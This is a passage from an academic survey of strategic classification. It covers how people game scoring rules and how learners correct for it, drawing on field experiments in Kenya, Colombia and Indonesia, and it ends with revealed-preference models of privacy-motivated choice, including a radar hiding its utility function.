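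Dong and colleagues assume that only agents with a negative label manipulate. Without this assumption, the best spam filter might be one that works only if honest senders also rewrite their emails to get past it. Honest agents also speed up learning, because their features do not depend on the rule, so the learner can calculate exactly which change to the rule would reduce its loss fastest. Cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many agents if nobody manipulates, and 10,000 times as many if a fixed share do.

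### Whether to reveal the rule

The learner announces its rule in all these models, but many real institutions keep theirs secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can last, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

Secrecy can help a learner that already knows what rule it wants. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give an example in which people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and those at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to one point, but no more. If the learner has to publish its cut-off, its best choice is 2. Everyone scoring 1 or above then raises their score to 2, and the learner classifies only 55% of people correctly.

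Now suppose that the learner still uses a cut-off of 2, but agents believe that it is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%. No unqualified agent goes all the way to 2, because the last stretch would take effort worth more than a tenth of the prize and raise the chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points. Agents at 1.9 or above are close enough to 2 for the move to be worthwhile. Only qualified agents reach 2, so the learner makes no mistakes.

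The learner benefits here because agents hold a mostly wrong belief, and the result depends on exactly what they believe. If agents gave a cut-off of 2 only a 5% chance, qualified people below 1.95 would not bother to climb either. Agents who saw a few rounds of decisions would also stop believing that the cut-off is 1.8. In general, the learner can announce part of its rule, as when a company tells job candidates which topics an interview will cover. Finding the best partial announcement is NP-hard when agents can hold arbitrary beliefs.

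Secrecy can badly hurt a learner that is still searching for the right rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who do not know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, as applicants might rely on a college's published cut-offs from earlier years. Each older rule gets γ times the weight of the one that followed it, where γ is between 0 and 1. The best guarantee for the learner's mistakes is then higher than with an open rule by a factor of up to about

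k_in / (1 − γ),

where k_in is the largest number of starting points from which agents can reach the same features.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because agents take time to forget old rules. Even after the learner has found the right rule, qualified people keep moving to where the old rule would have accepted them, and the learner wrongly rejects them. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the mistakes by about ten. The factor k_in comes from lost information. When agents know the rule, anyone the learner rejects had no reason to move, so their features are genuine. Agents who guess the rule may move and still be rejected, and the learner then cannot tell where they started. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some problems. Their bounds assume that the learner does not randomise and that a perfect rule exists.

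### Whether to randomise

According to Podimata, Braverman and Garg found in 2020 that a learner may have to randomise to be as accurate as possible. In the cut-off example, suppose the learner draws a cut-off between 55 and 65 at random after people have applied. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by at most a tenth, which equals the cost of gaining that point, so nobody has a reason to game. The learner misclassifies 2.5% of applicants, compared with 10% under a fixed cut-off of 60, and qualified people still bear no cost.

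Drawing the cut-off at random between 50 and 70 would also stop the group with half the costs from gaming. The learner would then misclassify 5% of each group, the same overall error as with the best single cut-off, but without the cost of gaming. However, applicants with the same score could get different decisions by chance, and Podimata notes that such rules can face legal problems.

A fixed cut-off of 70 makes no errors on the first group, whereas the lottery continually misclassifies 2.5%. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) therefore studies learners that draw a rule at random and show it to the agent before the agent responds. If the learner hides the draw, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

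In the realizable case, their method occasionally has the learner accept everyone, which reveals an agent's true features and lets the learner eliminate every rule that would have been wrong about that agent. The rest of the time, the learner picks one of the remaining rules at random. This pick is probably right unless many of those rules would be wrong about the next agent, in which case accepting everyone would eliminate many at once. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 agents, the learner accepts everyone about 2.6% of the time.

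Randomising reduces mistakes only for a limited period. Let T be the number of agents, d the Littlestone dimension and k the largest number of possible moves. Hutton and colleagues' randomised learner makes about √(T d log k) mistakes, while learners that do not randomise can make about dk. With d = 1, k = 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and ignoring constants, that is about 260 mistakes with randomising and 1,000 without. Hutton and colleagues also prove that once T exceeds dk², which is a million agents in this example, no randomised learner can do better than about dk mistakes on some problems. In the problem they use to show this, the same unqualified agent keeps returning and can game every rule but one, so each wrong guess eliminates only one rule.

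Hutton and colleagues have a more encouraging result for the case where no rule is perfect. Their method's regret grows as √(T log N), the best possible rate even without gaming. The previous bound grew roughly as T^(3/4). This result and the one for the realizable case assume that the learner knows the manipulation graph. The method must also sometimes be able to accept everyone, even if no rule on its list would do so. They prove that a learner restricted to its list cannot always achieve the same rate.

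### When agents do not best respond

Most of these results assume that agents know the rule, or hold definite beliefs about it, and respond perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) examines what happens if they do not, and Podimata summarises its main finding as the brittleness of the standard methods. In the cut-off example, suppose that only a share s of applicants respond to the rule and the rest show their true scores. A cut-off of 70 then wrongly rejects qualified people in their sixties who do not respond, giving an error of 10(1 − s)%. A cut-off of 60 wrongly accepts unqualified people in their fifties who do respond, giving an error of 10s%. The best cut-off is therefore 70 if slightly more than half of applicants respond, but it jumps to 60 if slightly fewer do. *Alternative Microfoundations* proposes a model in which agents respond to a slightly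 distorted version of the rule, so that their mistakes smooth out such jumps.

Agents may also misjudge which features matter. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who give some features too much weight and others too little. Some of them put in more effort than they need to cross the decision boundary, while others make an effort but still don't reach it. A method Podimata describes allows for such errors because it assumes only that nobody changes their features by more than a known distance, whatever their reasons.

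The costs of gaming may depend on the rule. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm knows that its present rule will affect later gaming costs, but not by how much. For instance, an admission test might create a market for cheap tutoring. If that halved the cost per point, the cut-off of 70 that had worked perfectly would let in everyone with a true score of 50 or more. Researchers can estimate such costs from data in several ways.

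The analysis changes if agents improve instead of gaming. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates the two by which features agents change, since only changes to causal features affect the true label. If the extra points in the cut-off example reflected real learning, every cut-off from 60 to 70 would produce no errors, because everyone who reached it would be qualified by then. In *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, Sharma and Sun (2025) show that a learner can do well by accepting only people it is sure about and leaving the rest to improve. Learning can then be easier than if nobody responded, but it can also be harder than with gaming, because a single wrongly accepted position may attract people who would otherwise have made a real improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents can choose either response, and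 they compare how hard each is and how well it works. If improvement is hard enough, everyone who acts chooses gaming. Moving the threshold changes who acts, but it does not make improvement the better choice.

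## Measuring how people manipulate, and correcting for it

Correcting for manipulation requires knowing how much agents will change their data for a given reward. Theorists usually assume the learner already has this information, but a real lender or government has to find it out.

### What official records reveal

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using their answers to a door-to-door survey on topics such as housing and education. Urban families who scored 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. After municipal officials learned the scoring formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at 47. Scores calculated from other household surveys, which nobody had a reason to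 distort, showed no such jump.

The recorded scores mostly matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually falsified the answers rather than the scores. In some municipalities, many families gave almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of them scored below 47. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians were trading eligibility for votes. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

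The 16% drop in reported flat-screen televisions came from an experiment in Indonesia, where the government added questions about televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, found that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions six months later, but the effect then faded. Television sales did not change, so people had changed what they told the government rather than what they bought. Neither reported nor actual ownership of SIM cards changed.

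Records like these show how people responded to one rule. A learner choosing among many possible rules needs to predict how people would respond to untried ones, which requires estimating how hard each behaviour is to change.

### Paying people to change their behaviour

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight obtained such estimates from a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025, first circulated in 2018). They modelled the experiment on "digital credit", small loans that a lender grants after an algorithm analyses how the applicant uses their phone. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

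The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to install it. Each week the app offered every participant a randomly chosen "challenge". In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones, so these weeks revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to a limit of 250 shillings. The researchers varied the rate at random and sometimes charged participants for a behaviour instead of paying them.

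The analysis assumes quadratic costs, as in the linear model of Frankel and Kartik, but lets them differ between behaviours. A participant with gaming ability γ_i who receives β_k per unit of behaviour k then changes it by

d = γ_i β_k / c_k,

where c_k measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The response to random payments therefore reveals c_k. The table gives some of the estimates, together with the change they imply for someone with a gaming ability of 1.

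| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing calls that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Totals were easier to change than averages or measures of day-to-day variation. The very high estimates of difficulty mean only that the experiment detected practically no response, because the estimation method produces high values when evidence of a response is weak.

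Participants also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found behaviours 9% easier to change, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation.

Björkegren and colleagues checked the assumption of quadratic costs, which implies that doubling the payment doubles the response. This was roughly true for payments, although participants seemed to respond less to charges. Individual estimates were often imprecise. For example, the direct estimate for texts was 25 extra texts for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16.

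### A regression that expects a response

An ordinary regression chooses a constant α and weights β_k to make predictions as close as possible to the true outcomes y in the existing data. It minimises the average of

(y − α − Σ β_k x_k)²,

where x_k is natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues replace natural behaviour with the behaviour they expect once the rule is in force:

(y − α − Σ β_k (x_k + γ_i β_k / c_k))².

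Each weight now appears twice because it affects both how the learner uses a behaviour and how far agents change that behaviour. Minimising this expression gives the best rule for a learner that can commit to it, so the learner can skip the rounds of retraining.

With a single behaviour, differences in gaming ability that are unrelated to the outcome add β⁴ Var(γ)/c² to the average squared error, much as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The corrected regression therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. If people with high values of y also find manipulation easier, the regression may instead put more weight on these behaviours, because manipulation is then a sign of type.

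The researchers simulate three behaviours, with half the agents having ten times the gaming ability of the others. An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated data and about 4,200 once agents respond. The corrected rule's error is 7.3 on unmanipulated data and 6.9 after agents respond. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10, so even the best linear rule reduces that error by less than a third.

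### Rewards for looking rich

In the last part of the Kenyan experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to predict that they were, for example, high earners. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and technical skill. The payment rose smoothly with the prediction. Some payments were set by an ordinary rule and others by a corrected one, and only some participants saw the formula; both were chosen at random. Those who saw the formula also got a calculator showing what different amounts of calling and texting would earn. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours, so that participants could understand them. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops less useful variables.

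For income, the standard rule paid 301 shillings, plus 0.63 for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, minus 0.40 for each text sent. The corrected rule paid 305 shillings, plus 0.54 for each call made, minus 0.11 for each text sent and 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening. The correction cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts sent by 73%.

Across all targets, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the formula, compared with only 39% when they could not. Without the formula, participants knew that the app was rewarding people who looked rich, but apparently not how rich people use their phones.

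The next table shows the typical error in dollars, measured as the square root of the average squared difference between the payment a participant received and the payment they should have received given their true characteristic.

| Situation | Standard rules | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| In use, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
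| Model's forecast for disclosure | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Disclosure increased the standard rules' error by 23%. Switching from hidden standard rules to disclosed corrected ones would increase error by only 9.3%. In the 2020 version of the paper, the second figure was about 8% and the first was also 23%. With the formulas disclosed, the corrected rules' error was 11% lower than the standard rules' (p = 0.021). The correction made little difference when the formulas were hidden, and in control weeks it made predictions about 2% worse. When it is unclear whether agents will discover the rule, protection against manipulation may be worth this small loss of accuracy.

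The result for income alone is much weaker. The corrected rule's error was 5% lower under disclosure, but with only 74 to 90 observations per rule, chance could easily explain the difference. The incentives were also small. Given the estimated costs of manipulation, a typical participant facing the standard income rule would send 11 fewer texts and make one more call, adding about 5 shillings to a payment that averaged 334.

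Phone use also predicted the targeted characteristics poorly. It explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even with unmanipulated data, predictions would be less than 2% more accurate than assigning everyone the average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the correction limits damage than that it preserves valuable information. In an updated appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose targets partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them. The average gain may therefore be larger than it would be for randomly chosen targets.

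The model also greatly overestimated the error of the standard rules, predicting 7.78 when the actual error was 4.64. It was better at ranking rules by how badly they would perform, and Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that invite heavy manipulation. When they removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from the model, it ranked disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no manipulation.

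### Simpler corrections

A learner might instead drop the behaviours that are easiest to change, though this still requires some idea of which ones those are. In simulations based on the Kenyan cost estimates, restricting the income rule to the harder half of the behaviours reduced the error when the rule was disclosed from $3.88 to $3.60, almost the same as the full correction's $3.59. For intelligence, the restriction discarded too much useful information and made predictions slightly worse than the standard rule's, while the full correction made them slightly better.

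In these simulations, retraining came close to the corrected rule after about four rounds and then deteriorated. For intelligence, it ended up less accurate than if the learner had never retrained.

Asking people to guess how others would respond is cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, how much a typical Kenyan would change various behaviours for a given payment. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. In simulations, rules based on these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

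### Buyers who have to guess the pricing rule

The Kenyan participants who did not see the formula mostly failed to game it. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) studied how well people guess when the learner is a seller. The product was a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. The researchers first paid 804 Americans a fixed sum to answer two surveys, one about attitudes to risk and one rating types of film. They also asked them at what prices they would buy the ticket. Since the answers did not affect anyone's price, the researchers took them as truthful and used them to build two pricing models, one for each survey.

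About 300 new participants then took the risk survey and another 300 took the film survey. They knew that a statistical model would use their answers to set a price for the ticket, but not how. The price was £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09, depending on the predicted value. After the survey, participants could pay £0.10 to hide their answers and get the price for anonymous buyers. That price was £1.85, but participants did not know this when they decided.

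In the risk survey, the answers to seven of the ten questions differed significantly from those in the first sample. Participants made themselves look more cautious, for instance by saying more often that they would sell an investment that had lost 14% of its value. The model's estimate of what they would pay fell by about 9 pence, from an average of about £2.17. In the film survey, the answers to only two questions differed, and the estimate did not fall. On average, the model's prices were about 9 pence higher for the film group than for the risk group.

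Some of the misreporting was misguided. People in the risk group exaggerated how much they expected their income to grow, even though people who expected more growth tended to value the ticket more. This did not hurt them, because the final pricing model did not use their answers to that question.

To check that these changes were attempts to affect the price, Bó and colleagues later gave the same surveys to about 300 people who knew that the price was fixed. Compared with this group, participants facing personalised prices still gave significantly different answers to four of the ten risk questions, but to none of the film questions.

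Bó and colleagues had expected the film group to hide their answers more often, since people who cannot tell which answers lead to a low price have more reason to avoid the model. Instead, 31% of the risk group paid to hide their answers, compared with 23% of the film group. Hiding was worthwhile for anyone facing the high price, because it cost 10 pence and saved 24. Among those who did not hide their answers, 76% of the film group would have gained by hiding them, compared with 33% of the risk group. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people did not believe their taste in films could affect the price of a lottery ticket. Participants in a later sample also rated the risk questions as more sensitive, so some people may have hidden those answers for reasons unrelated to price.

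The film group's expected gain from the ticket, net of any privacy fee, averaged 23 pence per person, compared with 35 pence in the risk group, and the whole difference came from prices. These amounts depend on a crude pricing model that explained only 11% to 14% of the variation in what people would pay, so they are weak evidence about losses in real markets. The model matters less for the finding that people misreport more successfully when the questions are visibly related to the product.

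The seller in this experiment learned nothing from participants' decisions to hide, but it might have been able to infer how much they valued the ticket. Among participants offered the ticket at £1.85, those who had paid for privacy were 11 percentage points more likely to buy it. They may have valued the ticket more, or they may have felt safer buying at a price that did not depend on their answers. If they did value it more, a seller that noticed the pattern would have a reason to raise the anonymous price.

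### What the correction needs

The Kenyan method is easiest to apply before any rule is in force, when a learner can observe natural behaviour. A lender that already scores applicants has no such data. Björkegren and colleagues show that this lender can estimate natural behaviour and manipulation costs together by randomly varying its current rule, but the results then depend more on the model being right. The learner also needs to know the true outcomes for a group of people, and needs enough variation in the reward for each behaviour it might use.

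The method does not necessarily require observing the same person more than once. The researchers repeatedly redrew their data, each time keeping only one randomly chosen week of incentives per participant, and the average cost estimates were almost identical to the originals. Any single draw would be noisier, so a lender that sees each applicant once would need a larger sample.

The estimates also leave out most connections between behaviours. Paying participants for missed incoming calls led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most such effects were too imprecise to use, so the final model set them all to zero. It therefore treats total texts sent and evening texts as independent, although the corrected income rule uses both and an evening text counts towards each.

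The costs of manipulation can change after the learner measures them. A phone company might cut the price of calls, or someone might write a program that sends texts automatically. The Indonesian households stopped under-reporting televisions within a few years at most, so a correction based on the six-month survey would soon have been too large. A learner could keep its estimates current by tying them to market prices, such as the price of a call, or by repeating the experiment.

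Larger rewards may lead people to manipulate in ways that a small experiment never reveals. One of the survey workers pointed out that if the app paid more per second of talk than the call cost, two friends could leave a line open all day. Quadratic costs rule this out because each extra minute costs more than the last. The Kenyan rules also paid a little more for each small change in behavior. A lender that only approves or rejects applicants could still use the estimated costs, but it would need a different model of how they respond.

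Finally, the method assumes that the person whose data change is also the one who makes the effort to change them. In Colombia, an official could alter a family's answers without any effort from the family, and the official's reasons for doing so depended on the next election. The government would have learned little about this kind of manipulation by paying households to change their behaviour.

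## When concern for privacy makes choices uninformative

The researchers in Kenya could measure manipulation because they set the reward for it themselves. People who hide their tastes for privacy are avoiding a loss that only they can feel, such as embarrassment at what others might conclude about them. If a learner has no information about the size of that loss, it may learn nothing from their choices.

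### Ordinary revealed preference

Economists use *revealed preference* theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, to infer what people like from what they choose. If someone picks x from a menu that also contains y and z, a learner using the theory concludes that they prefer x to both. A learner who saw the person's choice from every pair of objects would know that person's whole ranking.

Choices can also show that someone does not fit the theory. Under the *weak axiom*, a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. The *strong axiom* also rules out longer loops, such as picking x over y, y over z and z over x. With four objects there are 11 menus of two or more, and 20,736 ways to choose one object from each menu. Only 24 of these patterns satisfy the axioms, one for each ranking of the objects. A learner who sees all 11 choices will therefore almost always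 detect someone who chooses at random, and will know exactly how a consistent person ranks the objects.

### Caring about what a choice reveals

Cummings and colleagues describe a choice between cameras that all cost the same. Alice likes a disposable camera best, then a simple digital one, then a complicated professional one, but she doesn't want people to think she is afraid of technology. She takes the disposable camera when the only other option is the digital one. When the menu also includes the professional camera, she takes the digital one, because taking the disposable one would show that she prefers it to the professional one. Her choices violate the weak axiom even though she has a clear ranking of the cameras.

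In the model, the agent ranks pairs (x, B), where x is an object and B is the set of comparisons that the learner infers when she chooses x. If Alice picks x from a menu of x, y and z, she expects the learner to infer that she prefers x to y and x to z. She compares this pair with the pairs that would result from choosing y or z.

Cummings and colleagues place two restrictions on these preferences. *Monotonicity* means that, for any given object, the agent would rather reveal less. *Separability* means that if she prefers x to y when both lead to one set of inferences, she also prefers x to y when both lead to any other set. Separability implies that she has an underlying ranking of the objects, which the learner wants to know.

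These restrictions do not help the learner. For any set of choices and any ranking of the objects, some monotone and separable preference has that ranking and produces those choices. With four objects, each of the 20,736 possible patterns of choices is consistent with all 24 rankings. The learner therefore cannot rule out any ranking, or even distinguish a rational agent from one who chooses at random. Designing the menus does not help either, because the result holds for every collection of menus, including the collection of all menus.

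### Why every ranking fits

A person violates the weak axiom of revealed preference by comparing the same two options twice and giving different answers. An agent who cares about privacy never faces the same comparison in two different menus, because adding an object changes what every choice reveals. For example, if Alice takes a disposable camera from a menu of two objects, she reveals one comparison, but if she takes it from a menu of three, she reveals two. These are different options to her, so her choice from one menu does not restrict her choice from the other.

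The proof collects all the preferences that the agent must have:

- She prefers each object she chose, with its inferences, to each object she rejected, with the inferences it would have produced.
- She prefers any object with fewer inferences to the same object with those inferences and more.
- When the inferences are the same, she prefers the object that stands higher in the assumed ranking.

Szpilrajn's lemma, a standard result, extends this list to a complete ranking of all pairs if the list contains no loop. A loop would move step by step from each pair to a less preferred one and return to where it started, and the list contains none. Each monotonicity step increases the number of inferences, and no other step reduces it, so a loop cannot include a monotonicity step.

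A step based on an actual choice from menu A ends at a rejected object y, paired with what choosing y from A would have revealed. Those inferences identify both y and A. Another choice step could start from them only if the agent had chosen y from A, but she rejected it. The remaining steps keep the inferences fixed and move down the assumed ranking, so they never lead back to the start.

The theorem concerns what choices can rule out, not what they make likely. A learner with good reason to think that few people mind who knows about their camera can still use Bayes' rule to learn from their choices. But its conclusions then depend on that belief, and the learner cannot test the belief from the choices without further assumptions. Cummings and colleagues suggest that companies and intelligence agencies may dislike discussing their monitoring openly partly because the data lose much of their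 value once people know they are being monitored.

### Agents who expect a more sophisticated learner

A learner who notices that Alice's camera choices violate the weak axiom could conclude that she cares about privacy, and she may want to hide that too. Cummings and colleagues model this with a hierarchy like the levels of foresight in retraining. A level-0 agent does not care about privacy. A level-1 agent expects the learner to treat her as level 0, as Alice does in the camera example.

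A level-2 agent expects the learner to treat her as level 1. When she takes the digital camera, she expects the learner to infer that she prefers "the digital camera and what it reveals" to "the disposable camera and what it reveals", and she decides whether she minds this. The negative result holds at every level from 1 up, because each choice from each menu still leads to a distinct set of inferences.

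Alice has little reason to go beyond level 2. Choices that violate the axioms show that she is not at level 0, but no choices can rule out level 1, because level-1 preferences fit every pattern of choices.

### An additive model

A more specific model can be refuted. Cummings and colleagues propose that choosing x from a menu gives the agent

u(x) − Σ v(x, y),

where the sum runs over every rejected object y. The number u(x) is the value of the object, and v(x, y), which cannot be negative, is the loss from revealing a preference for x over y.

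Suppose Alice values the disposable, digital and professional cameras at 5, 4 and 1. She minds revealing only that she prefers the disposable camera to the professional one, and revealing this lowers her payoff by 2. When only the disposable and digital cameras are available, she chooses the disposable one, which gives her 5 rather than 4. When the professional camera is also available, the disposable one gives her only 3, so she switches to the digital one.

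Cummings and colleagues show that the following six choices over four objects cannot fit the additive model.

| Choice without y | Choice when y is added | What the switch implies |
|---|---|---|
| z from {x, z} | x from {x, y, z} | v(z, y) > v(x, y) |
| x from {x, w} | w from {x, y, w} | v(x, y) > v(w, y) |
| w from {w, z} | z from {w, y, z} | v(w, y) > v(z, y) |

In the top row, adding y makes the agent switch from z to x, although both were already available. The only change is that y adds a penalty of v(z, y) to choosing z and v(x, y) to choosing x, so v(z, y) must be larger than v(x, y). The three implications form a cycle, so they cannot all hold.

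Finding such a loop refutes the model, but data without one may still not fit. The complete test has one inequality for each rejected object in each menu, and uses linear programming to check whether any values of u and v satisfy them all. The six choices give nine inequalities in 16 unknowns. Observing a choice from every menu that can be formed from 20 objects would give about 9.4 million, so Cummings and colleagues suggest that looking for loops may be more practical.

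They also say that a learner can read the agent's ranking from u once it has found values that fit. This requires a further assumption, because other values may fit equally well. Suppose Alice values the disposable camera at only 3, but loses an extra 2 whenever she reveals that she prefers something else to it. From the menu of two, the disposable camera gives her 3 and the digital one 2. From the menu of three, the disposable camera gives her 1 and the digital one 2. Her choices are the same as before, but her favourite is now the digital camera.

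The same adjustment works for any object. If its value falls and the loss from rejecting it rises by the same amount, the agent is worse off by that amount whether she takes the object or not, so her choices don't change. With suitable adjustments, any choices that fit the additive model are consistent with every ranking.

The learner can make progress if it knows a limit on the losses. If no single revelation costs more than V, choosing x over y from a menu of n objects shows that

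u(x) > u(y) − (n − 1)V.

With V = 0.5, a choice from a pair shows that the rejected object is better than the chosen one by less than 0.5, if at all. A choice from five objects shows only that each rejected object is better by less than 2, if at all. Menu design now matters because smaller menus are more informative.

### Learners with correct beliefs

At every level of the hierarchy, Alice imagines a learner who reasons to a fixed depth and may be wrong about her. But if everyone with her tastes avoids the disposable camera, a learner who knows this will not take the choice of a digital camera as proof of a preference for digital ones. In *Perception Games and Privacy*, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014) point out that the model of Cummings and colleagues has no equilibrium between choices and inferences. In Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's model, the agent cares about the learner's belief about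 her type, which must follow from Bayes' rule given how each type actually behaves.

In the main example, Alice is equally likely to be left-wing or right-wing, and reading the blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her. If the learner thinks she is left-wing with probability p, she loses 2|p − ½|. She therefore loses nothing if p stays at ½, and 1 if the learner becomes certain of her views, even if the learner is wrong.

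This game has three equilibria. In the first, both types read the right-wing blog. A left-wing Alice gets 0 and would still get 0 if she switched, because the learner would then be certain that she was left-wing. In the second, both types read the left-wing blog, for the same reason. In the third, each type reads the matching blog and gets 1 − 1 = 0. Switching would give −1, because Alice would be reading the wrong blog and the learner would still be certain about her.

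The learner therefore finds out nothing in two of the equilibria and everything in the third, although Alice's tastes and privacy concerns are the same in all three. If many people are in her position, the learner can tell which equilibrium they are playing, because an even split between the blogs means that everyone is reading the one that matches their taste.

Gradwohl and Smorodinsky also give a general condition for an equilibrium in which everyone takes the same action, assuming that people's worst outcome is for the learner to become certain of their true type. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when, for some action, every type would rather take it and stay hidden than take any other action and be exposed. If the matching blog were worth more than 1, no blog would meet this condition, and each person would read their own matching blog.

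People who do not care about privacy can make hiding pointless for those who do. Suppose reading the blog that matches one's views is worth 0.8, and a share s of people always read it because they do not mind who knows their views. If everyone else reads the right-wing blog, its readers are still mostly right-wing, and a privacy-conscious person who reads it loses s/(2 − s) in privacy. A left-wing person who reads the left-wing blog instead gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Once s exceeds one third, the loss from hiding is greater than 0.2, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to read the matching blog.

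Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove that, in a more general setting, full separation is the only equilibrium when enough people are unconcerned about privacy and the benefit of the preferred action is large enough. They apply this result to Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg's claim that people had become comfortable sharing more information. Some people may share openly only because hiding no longer works, so open sharing does not show that everyone is comfortable with it.

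A learner may also be able to buy information. *Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2014) describes a car insurer that offers a client a coupon for either an eyewear shop or a car race, hoping to find out whether the client has bad eyesight or likes fast driving. The client wants the coupon that matches their type, but has to pay the insurer more if it learns that type.

For example, suppose the two types are equally common and the matching coupon is worth 0.2. If the insurer assigns probability p to the client's true type, the client pays 1 − (1 − p)². In equilibrium, clients ask for the matching coupon 60% of the time, so the insurer assigns probability 0.6 to the type that matches the request. An honest client gets 0.2 − 0.84 = −0.64, and a dishonest one also gets −0.64, paying 0.64 with no benefit from the coupon, so clients are willing to randomise. A coupon worth 0.6 would raise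 the share of honest requests to 80%.

Chen and colleagues find that behaviour depends heavily on how the insurer benefits from the information. If the client pays a fixed sum whenever the insurer guesses their type correctly, and coupon values are fixed, at least one type of client always makes the same request. If coupon values vary continuously between clients, those whose values are above a threshold ask honestly and the rest lie. No client randomises, but their choices look random to an insurer who cannot see their coupon values.

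### Hiding from a consistency test

An agent who hides its preferences usually has to accept something it likes less, and researchers working on radar have studied how small this sacrifice can be. They use a version of revealed preference for choices made under changing prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains this version. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she must like the first at least as much. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* forbids any loop of such comparisons in which she passed over a basket strictly cheaper than the one she bought.

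*Afriat's theorem*, from 1967, says that purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function that rises with every good explains them. To apply it, the learner looks for numbers Uₖ and λₖ > 0 such that, for every pair of weeks k and s,

Uₛ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ(cost of basket s in week k − cost of basket k in week k).

Here Uₖ is the utility of the basket bought in week k, and λₖ is the value of an extra pound that week. Under the inequality, another basket's utility can exceed Uₖ by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost. Linear programming can find values of Uₖ and λₖ that satisfy the inequalities, if they exist. Usually many sets of values work, so the learner gets a range of possible utility functions.

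A shopper spends £6 a week on apples and pears. Apples cost £1 and pears £2 in the first week, and the prices are reversed in the second. Her utility is √apples + √pears, so her best choice each week is four of the cheaper fruit and one of the more expensive. The table shows what happens if she buys a different mixture in both weeks.

| Cheaper fruit | Dearer fruit | Cost of the other week's basket | Satisfies the axiom? | Utility lost |
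|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | £9.00 | yes | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | £7.50 | yes | 1.4% |
| 2 | 2 | £6.00 | only just | 5.7% |
| 1 | 2.5 | £4.50 | no | 14% |

When she buys her best baskets, the other week's basket costs £3 more than she has. Halving this gap lowers her utility by only 1.4%, because small moves away from the best choice have little effect. Closing it completely lowers her utility by about four times as much. In the last row, she could have afforded the other week's basket with money to spare in both weeks, so no utility function that rises with both fruits can explain her purchases.

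*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies this idea to a radar that adjusts itself to whatever it is tracking. The learner is a target that varies its manoeuvres, as a shop might vary its prices, and watches how the radar responds. If the target works out the radar's utility function, it can jam the radar more effectively. To hide its utility function, the radar calculates how far that function is from failing Afriat's test, decides what fraction of this margin to remove, and finds the responses that remove it with the least loss of utility.

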